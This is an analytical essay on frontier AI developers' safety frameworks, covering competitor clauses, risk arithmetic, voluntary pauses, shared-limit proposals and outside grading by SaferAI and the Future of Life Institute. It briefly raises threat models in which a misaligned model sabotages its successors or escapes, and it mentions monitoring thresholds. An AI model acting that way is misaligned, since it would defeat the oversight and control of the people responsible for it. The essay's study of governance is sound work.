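This delay looks a lot like what Appendix A would require of a company in the lead. It came less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, and it affects both development and deployment. But Amodei estimates that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so it would be difficult for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay fits better with the sentence that leaves Anthropic free to take precautions when the appendix does not apply. Other parts of the policy also apply once the threshold is met, such as the planned security projects and outside review of significantly redacted reports that cover a highly capable model. An announcement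 about those would not mean that Anthropic had invoked a competitor clause.

If the delay was voluntary, Anthropic has done more by itself than its policy required, and more than some observers expected. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as meaning that the company would do nothing alone to slow the frontier except admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company). The blog techtrenches.dev gives Anthropic less credit, pointing out that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The blog also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. If so, the company has already given up much of a lead once without a clause requiring it to, and a smaller lead makes the clause less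 likely to require a delay next time.

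## Whether a developer should judge its risk against that of its rivals

Competitor clauses rest on an argument about what one company's caution can achieve:

- The total risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does.
- If the others carry on, one developer's restraint lowers the total only slightly.
- A careful developer that holds back loses influence over the industry and falls behind in safety research.
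- Its standards should therefore depend on those of its rivals.

Anthropic's policy relies most heavily on the argument that a company slowing down alone would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, describes this collective action problem as the company's main reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. OpenAI's framework relies more on the claim that restraint achieves little, because a rival's unprotected model limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can do.

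Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, gives the fullest personal defence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), speaking for himself and not the company, writes that getting responsible developers to slow down while others rush ahead is not good and was never part of the plan.

### Marginal risk and open models

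People argued about marginal risk in the dispute over open-weight models before OpenAI gave the term a section of its framework and Anthropic made it part of its Risk Reports. Critics of open release pointed out that people could learn how to make a pathogen from a downloadable model. Defenders replied that people might learn this just as well from a search engine or a textbook, so the critics should measure what the model added, which is also the reasoning behind uplift.

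A competitor clause adds rivals' models to the baseline against which a developer measures its own model's risk. A rival company can usually add filters to its model or take it offline, whereas nobody can withdraw a published textbook. Including the rival's model in the baseline therefore treats a reversible decision as if it were permanent. Downloaded weights are the exception, because they are as hard to recall as a book.

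### How five small risks add up

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%. If one developer stopped, that would fall to about 3.9%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than one percentage point to the total risk, and use this to justify continuing.

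When rivals are reckless, a careful company's share of the total risk falls much more than the amount of risk it could remove by stopping. Suppose the careful company runs a 1% risk and its four rivals each run a 10% risk. The total is about 35%, and the careful company accounts for roughly a fiftieth of it, compared with a fifth if all five ran a 1% risk. By stopping, it would still lower the total by 0.66 percentage points, compared with 0.96 if its rivals also ran a 1% risk. A company that looked only at its share would conclude that restraint had become almost pointless, even though two thirds of the benefit remained.

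The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is more plausible for some dangers than for others. A misaligned model could sabotage its successors or escape without help from another company's model, so those risks mostly add up across companies. Misuse risks overlap more, because a terrorist needs only one model that will help him. If he can already download a good one, a second adds little risk.

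The case for judging risk against rivals is therefore strongest for misuse and weakest for misalignment. Anthropic's policy does nearly the opposite. It keeps its protections against biological misuse in place whatever rivals do, but its duties to delay a model that automates research depend on what rivals do. Difficulty may explain this better than risk does, because Anthropic already has the biological protections and expects the stronger measures to be far harder to achieve.

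The same arithmetic can also support stricter standards. If society would accept a total risk of 1%, each of five developers could run only about 0.2%, and each of ten only about 0.1%. A company that judged risk by the total would have to become more careful as dangerous rivals multiplied. Defenders of competitor clauses can fairly reply that no company can bring the total down to 1% by itself if the others refuse, but this supports setting a common limit more than it supports letting a company loosen its own.

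### How ten small adjustments add up

A standard that depends on what rivals do can also weaken gradually. Suppose a company loosens its safeguards ten times, and each adjustment raises its risk by 10%. The risk ends up at 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original level. If the risk starts at 1%, the first adjustment adds only a tenth of a percentage point, and the risk does not double until the eighth. If all five developers did the same, their combined risk would rise from 4.9% to about 12% through decisions that each looked small.

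OpenAI's conditions would slow this process but might not stop it. OpenAI promises to assess that "the adjustment" does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This wording suggests that it judges each adjustment separately, so ten increases of 10% could all pass if it did not consider 10% meaningful. It must also confirm that a rival has changed the risk, so it could not loosen its requirements at will. Its public acknowledgements would let outsiders count the adjustments and object to them, but not block them.

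OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would keep two companies that both made it from repeatedly loosening their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the rival's, the rival could not cite OpenAI as a reason to loosen its own, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. However, a third company without such a promise could keep cutting its safeguards, and OpenAI could keep loosening its own as long as they stayed stronger than that company's.

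Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its biological protections prevents drift in that area unless the company amends the policy. For other risks, Anthropic must assess the overall level in each Risk Report, so a 2.6-fold rise should eventually become visible. But labels such as "very low" and "low" are too coarse to show a 10% rise, and the policy sets no level at which Anthropic must stop.

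A better clause would measure every adjustment against the original level of risk and cap the total increase. With a cap of 10%, the company in the example could make the first adjustment but not the second.

### What restraint costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a safety-minded company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). He gives an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, which is one reason for wanting to stay there.

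Amodei also admits that Anthropic can, to some extent, pull other developers up from behind. Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic can do this from second place, it loses less by slowing down than the argument for competitor clauses assumes. Racing to stay ahead also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. If Anthropic's restraint changes what others do, its effect is larger than Anthropic's own share of the risk would suggest. But these measures were affordable, as Anthropic says of its own protections, and rivals may be less willing to copy a measure that takes a product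 off the market.

Karnofsky expects a unilateral pause to backfire in the present political climate by making Anthropic look deluded and helping its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, because nobody can accuse it of trying to escape defeat. He objects mainly to promising a pause in advance, and does not rule one out in other circumstances.

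The pauses of 2026 give a rough idea of how much a developer loses by pausing. OpenAI says that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Neither company appears to have lost its place among the leaders, although Anthropic's delay has only just begun. At most, this shows that a leading developer can hold back for weeks without losing its place, whereas the dispute is about months or years.

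In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe this sort of policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. He may still be right, since OpenAI and Anthropic attributed these pauses to the safety, security and alignment work they wanted to do, not to a promise in a framework. But the pauses weaken the broader idea that competition makes voluntary restraint unrealistic.

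### What companies know about each other

A company that ties its standards to a rival's has to know what the rival is doing. Karnofsky says a rival's safeguards are very hard to learn about, and even its capabilities often are, especially when a model is still in training or used only internally. He cites this as a reason to keep Anthropic's competitor commitments modest. If Anthropic promised to pause whenever it lacked proof of a rival's conduct, it could end up taking a very costly step that nobody thought wise.

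In its proposal of November 30, OpenAI says that it, too, often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Yet one clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what a rival has done. OpenAI could seldom use that clause unless it read the requirement loosely, in which case it would be adjusting its safeguards on a guess.

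Self-interest is likely to bias a developer's estimate of its rivals' risk, because a developer that finds its rivals reckless gets more freedom. Williams and Freund similarly argue that using Anthropic's old exception for rivals would have given the company an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when that was false.

Karnofsky replies that a strict, unconditional rule also distorts judgement. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Both complaints are convincing, because a company is tempted to understate the danger of its own model under a strict rule and to overstate the danger of its rivals' models under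 a comparative one. The conflict of interest remains under either rule, but an outside judge could remove it.

METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, dealt with self-interest differently. A developer could keep scaling despite the danger if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was "no longer safe". Few companies would make that admission for a small commercial advantage. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, but it can still maintain that overall risk has barely changed.

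Karnofsky would now tone down METR's language. He thinks METR overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger, since a company can be stuck for a long time in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". A company there could not honestly announce that a catastrophe was imminent, but it could announce that it no longer had a good argument for safety. That would be embarrassing enough to discourage companies from doing it casually.

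### Whether rivals match a conditional promise

A promise that lapses when a rival behaves badly may give the rival little reason to behave well. If one company keeps a high standard whatever its rivals do, its customers and employees can ask why the others do not. That contrast is weaker if the company has said it will lower its standard to match a careless rival's.

Game theory suggests that a company could give a rival a better incentive to be careful by promising to be careful only as long as the rival is. In a prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would rather both be careful than both race. If the first company is careful unconditionally, the second can race and keep the whole advantage. If the first company makes the conditional promise instead, racing becomes less attractive to the second over time, because the first will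 soon race too and both will be worse off than if they had been careful.

This works only if each company can see what the others are doing and would prefer mutual caution. Karnofsky doubts both conditions. He says today's situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore describes Anthropic's competitor commitments as a signal of its intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem. If he is right about those companies, a clause that permits loosening would let a careful developer relax its commitments without making its less careful rivals more cautious.

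Critics asked him whether Anthropic had started a race to the bottom by dropping its implied promise to pause before any other company did. He answered that the promise was doing little good, since a company that had made such a promise for show would abandon it as soon as it became a burden. He also thought that giving it up at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal than revising it early.

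### GovAI's change of mind

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They thought that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They doubted that governments would react the same way to a Risk Report that admitted to an unacceptable risk but justified deployment anyway.

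They came to see the change more favourably after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for rivals, which would have given it an incentive to play down its own risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why and added other measures. They preferred the third option because they considered it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not follow in practice. They also valued the Risk Reports, the roadmap of safety goals and the promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards.

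Williams and Freund's conclusion depends on their prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is why they did not think it had given up much. A reader who believes that Anthropic would have kept its old promise under pressure should be less satisfied with the exchange. They also point out a change that the word "conditional" can obscure. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The old arrangement leaves the stronger safeguards in place when nobody knows what the rivals are doing.

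GovAI's analysis warned that other companies might use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to a Risk Report. It also argued that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

### Proposals for shared limits

Anthropic has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted the first step alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted companies to work on voluntary standards while legislation was pending, and that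 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements. The law would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models. It would also require independent tests, and the government could block unsafe models. Other elements are embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing.

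Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is between a sixth and a quarter of the period it wants the law to require of everyone. The difference is an unusually clear measure of how much competition can weaken a standard, although Anthropic may also be starting small because the practice is new.

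OpenAI published its own proposal on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. It would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals. But InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

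That omission is notable because OpenAI wrote in a June blueprint for federal law that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that those choices should be made through democratic processes. A threshold that companies agree among themselves would be better than one that each sets alone, but it would not meet that standard.

Google DeepMind's public position is less developed. Its February 2025 framework recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and Google signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Common Dreams considers Amodei's plan more detailed and explicit about limits than anything from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft or xAI. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposal, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These releases are not evidence that the models were unsafe,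 and a company can favour common limits while still releasing models until those limits exist. A competitor clause expresses much the same position.

### Whether shared limits would replace competitor clauses

A legal limit that covered every serious developer would remove most of the case for loosening safeguards. OpenAI could not cite a rival's missing safeguards if the law required both companies to have them. A regulator that found a violation could act against the rival instead of accepting lower standards from everyone else. With embedded evaluators, a company would no longer have to guess what its competitors were doing.

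A voluntary agreement would do less. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. After such a retreat, the remaining members would have to decide whether to keep their own promises, which is the decision competitor clauses are meant to address. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Under an agreement made up of such promises, no developer would have to act without verification.

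Verification is proving difficult. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He also suspects that an unwilling company could game a legal duty to publish risk assessments without much difficulty. In a July 2026 letter, AI company staff acknowledged that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier (Fortune, 2026).

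Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from running joint safety tests and sharing information. An agreement to delay products carries more legal risk because it resembles the bargains between competitors that antitrust law is meant to prevent. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

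Even a good American law would not bind Chinese developers or recall weights that people have already downloaded, so companies would still have some reason to compare themselves with others. Amodei proposes restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thinks would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be careful. A regulator could also be badly run. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei does not discuss how to constrain regulators, and that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect incumbents.

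Clauses that tighten a company's standards would still be useful under any of these arrangements. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, and a developer that promised to match a rival's better safeguard could exceed that minimum without waiting for Congress.

Shared limits would also not settle how cautious the industry should be. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Only the first depends on competitors. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still refuse, rivals are only part of the reason Anthropic will not promise to stop, and an agreement that bound every rival would not resolve the rest of the disagreement.

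## How outside observers grade the documents

No law or agreement yet sets common limits for frontier developers, so outsiders have to choose their own standard for judging the frameworks. Two groups publish scores. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, applies rules adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts for letter grades. METR describes what the documents have in common without ranking them.

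### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, which makes 780 separate judgements. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
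- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it is near the limit.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who hears about it.

Each criterion gets one of seven marks between 0% and 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower mark than a commitment such as "we will". The researchers read only the frameworks, although SaferAI's 2024 ratings had also used system cards and research papers. They reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may record something a company did once. Counting every publication would also favour companies that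 publish a lot.

The table shows the five leading developers, the third-placed and last-placed companies, and two summary rows.

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
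| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best existing provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Risk analysis is the weakest area. Even a framework that combined every company's best provisions would score only 39% on it. No company states what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. Within risk treatment, the median score for measures against loss of control is 6%, because most companies describe research they plan to do rather than safeguards they will apply.

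The best individual provisions are in governance, but few companies adopt them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the best governance provisions are stronger because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that an AI company could copy, whereas nobody has established methods for measuring the risk from a frontier model. Low adoption of governance provisions is easier to fix than the lack of measurement methods. Most companies already explain fairly well how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve score at least 50% for this.

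A framework that copied the best provision on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision comes from a company outside the leading five. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a committee of executives for AI risk and promises annual external audits. Naver, a South Korean internet company, evaluates its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills.

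The leading developers could presumably adopt many of these provisions. But a promise is easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger it, so G42's commitments are only limited evidence of what OpenAI could accept. No company has tried operating under the combined framework.

### From a quotation to a mark

One criterion is whether a framework defines a risk tolerance, the most risk the company is willing to accept, for every area of risk it covers. A description in words, such as a scenario, is enough.

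Meta gets the highest mark, 75%. For each area, it lists catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI gets 50%. It gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind gets 10% because version 3.0 of its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase, and explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment.

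These marks follow the checklist, but Meta's seems generous. A list of outcomes to prevent describes how bad a harm would be, but a tolerance also has to specify how likely the company would let it be, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year of an attack that kills over 100 people. Stelling and colleagues cover this with a separate criterion, on which no company scores above 10%. OpenAI scores 10% for its definition of severe harm, which gives numbers of deaths and dollars but no probability.

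Overall, Meta scores 22% for setting a tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. These combined scores are more informative than Meta's single mark of 75%, which could suggest that the company had nearly solved the problem when it has barely started work on it.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Within that domain it uses SaferAI's four areas, and SaferAI also supplied evidence. The Institute's staff collected material until June 3 and arranged it in grading sheets. Seven experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every domain. Experts could weigh the four areas as they liked, and the Institute averaged their grades.

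The table compares the framework grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with SaferAI's scores.

| Developer | SaferAI, 2025 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
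| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

The last four companies have not published their own frameworks. They got credit only for signing general safety commitments and, at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for having dedicated safety teams.

Panel members considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with definitions, risk tiers, a named officer in charge and outside reviews. They credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to RAND's levels. They thought Meta's threat modelling was strong but its coverage of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. They found some useful thresholds in xAI's framework, but nobody with clear authority to act on them.

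The Future of Life Institute concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Thresholds are rarely numerical, audits are rarely independent, and it is often unclear who could stop a release. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold. It also recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before many employees have access, because OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before internal deployment, which partly addresses this last recommendation.

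The Institute's main recommendation for Anthropic is to restore the pause commitment it weakened in version 3.0. One panel member wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute also wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to the level of risk.

Both recommendations have drawbacks that a grade doesn't show. GovAI's analysts came to prefer an honest account of Anthropic's constraints to a promise they thought the company would not keep. Numerical thresholds would make it easier to see when Anthropic had crossed one, but the company would need a way to replace the numbers as its tests saturate without quietly relaxing the thresholds.

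Anthropic's framework grade nevertheless rose from C+ to B- after the company dropped the commitment. The new version added published Risk Reports and outside reviews, and the panel also considered the company's separate compliance document. Members who valued these additions may have outweighed those who objected to the dropped commitment. A reader who saw only the two grades would think the framework had become stronger and would miss the change the Institute most wants Anthropic to undo.

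### Comparison with the EU code

The Future of Life Institute also compares each company's documents with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Panel members can use this comparison as background, but it doesn't determine their grades.

The code requires companies to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, partly through open-ended testing, and use at least state-of-the-art methods to model how each risk could lead to harm.

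| Developer and documents compared | The four required risks | Looking for unknown risks | Modelling the path to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and Frontier Compliance Framework | All four, but cyber offence and manipulation only in the compliance document | Research, expert advice, monitoring and incidents, with no specified search before deployment | Required in Risk Reports |
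| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | Weapons and cyber; loss of control partly; manipulation absent | Adversarial testing and bug bounties | Required for every tracked category, with no method named |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | All four | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas matter | Used to set thresholds, with no method named |
| Meta: versions 1.1 and 2 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber and loss of control; radiological and nuclear risks as an emerging field | Threat modelling when a model has new capabilities | Workshops with experts, followed by new tests |
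| xAI: August 2025 framework | Weapons, cyber and loss of control | No specific process | Five steps for biological and chemical weapons only |

Of the five companies, only Google DeepMind covers all four risks in a single voluntary framework. Anthropic relies on its separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover cyber offence.

The comparison of risk identification leaves out OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six days before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. This makes OpenAI look weaker next to Anthropic than it would if both companies' legal documents were counted. Stelling and colleagues left out Anthropic's compliance framework because they considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive, which avoided this imbalance.

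Companies do poorly on unknown risks in both assessments. SaferAI gives no company more than 10% for its process for discovering new areas of risk. OpenAI once promised more in its 2023 beta framework, which included a dedicated workstream for adding new risk categories as they emerged.

### Descriptions without grades

Most of the twelve companies' policies mention halting development, but few make a firm promise to do it. In its December 2025 checklist of common elements, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the policies. SaferAI scored the same companies on their commitment to halt, and gave none of them more than 50% and eight of them 25% or less.

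METR's approach starts from what developers already do, so it is good at showing what has become normal. It can also establish that a practice is feasible, because several companies have already promised it. But METR's list is unlikely to include an element that every company has left out, however important. SaferAI's criteria can reveal such a gap. For example, all twelve companies score 0% on the criterion for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

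The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not rank the companies either. It describes frameworks as one part of AI risk management and notes that most such measures are still voluntary.

### Why the rankings differ

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be. If SaferAI overlooked something important, the Institute's panel could easily have overlooked it too.

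SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Institute graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta in December 2025. New versions of the frameworks probably don't explain the disagreement, since both companies published their current ones only in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta describes its risk modelling and its monitoring after release in more detail, whereas Google DeepMind often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other assessments also consider safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better.

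That explanation accounts well for the overall company grades, but less well for grades in the Institute's framework domain, which is supposed to cover the published frameworks. Different weights could explain part of the gap. On SaferAI's figures, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter, but no choice of weights would put it more than seven points ahead. The panel must have read the texts differently from SaferAI, or graded partly on what its members already knew about the two companies. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to one step, after Meta published a much fuller framework.

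The choice of standard also affects how good the whole industry looks. Measured against practices from aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic's 34% looks like a clear failure. Measured against the best that AI companies have promised so far, it is 34 out of a possible 54, or 63%, which looks like a respectable start. The companies rank in the same order either way. The stricter standard is better for judging whether the frameworks are adequate, since all of them may fall short, while comparing companies with each other is better for deciding what to ask of a company this year.

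### How reliable the grades are

At SaferAI, one researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the marks for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because this produces a single agreed mark, readers can't tell how far apart the graders were initially. They can still check every mark, because the researchers publish the quotations and reasoning behind it.

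Some of the marks look questionable. xAI gets 50% for its policy on halting, the same as OpenAI, although OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical and xAI writes only that it "may" shut a system down. xAI's mark for safeguards against misuse, on the other hand, may be too low. Stelling and colleagues write that no company sets a measurable standard for these safeguards, and they give none of them more than 10%, but xAI's framework requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The graders may have counted this limit as a measure of risk instead, but it seems close to what the criterion requires.

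Small disagreements like these can change the order of companies with similar scores. If every criterion counted equally, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Two or three such changes could reverse Meta's lead over Google DeepMind or Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, while closing the gap between Anthropic and the median company would take about forty. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would also disappear if governance counted for less than about a fifth of the total.

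The Future of Life Institute keeps individual panel members' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. If five members graded a domain and one changed a company's grade from C to B, the average would rise by 0.2 points. That is often enough to move the company up a step, because the steps are only 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. xAI's framework grade fell one step between the two editions, although the framework dated from August 2025 both times. One new member had joined the panel, and the others may have become stricter.

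OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary, so the change in letter grade exaggerates a small change in score. The Institute's own report gives a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the C. The retreat in the headline is real, but such a small drop in OpenAI's score is very weak evidence of it.

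#### The graders' own positions

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The graders did not necessarily favour G42, since a company advised by people who believe in a particular approach to risk management will probably produce a document that scores well by that approach's standards. But SaferAI's involvement makes G42's score weaker evidence that its framework is good, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade G42, so there is no second score to compare.

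The Institute says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest. They still have opinions about policy, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The panel may well judge competitor clauses more harshly than company lawyers would. The Institute's own views also affect the overall grades. Its 37 indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither indicator belongs to the framework domain, so the framework grades are a better guide to the documents than the overall grades.

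METR originally proposed this kind of policy and now reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. It therefore knows the subject unusually well, but it also has a reason to want the approach to succeed.

#### What developers say about the grades

Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. This was the first time since the Index began that xAI did not answer.

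Developers seem to have said little in public about their grades, with the exception of Mistral. In an AFP report published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objects that the Index does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. The objection is fair for some safeguards, because a company cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But it is a poor defence of the F that Mistral got for having no framework, because a developer of open models can still decide which capabilities would be too dangerous to release. It also has more reason to decide beforehand, since it cannot take a model back after release.

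### What a grade can show about a text

Grading is most useful for finding gaps and tracking changes between versions. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that version 3.0 was vaguer in several places. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI progress, and named three internal councils that might review decisions. Version 3.0 replaces these with "historical rates" and an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also lets the company cite its marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment. This is closer to OpenAI's competitor clause than the general reservation in version 2.0 was.

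They found a similar change at xAI. Between February and August 2025, the company replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. Anthropic explained why it dropped its pause commitment, so outsiders can at least argue with its reasons.

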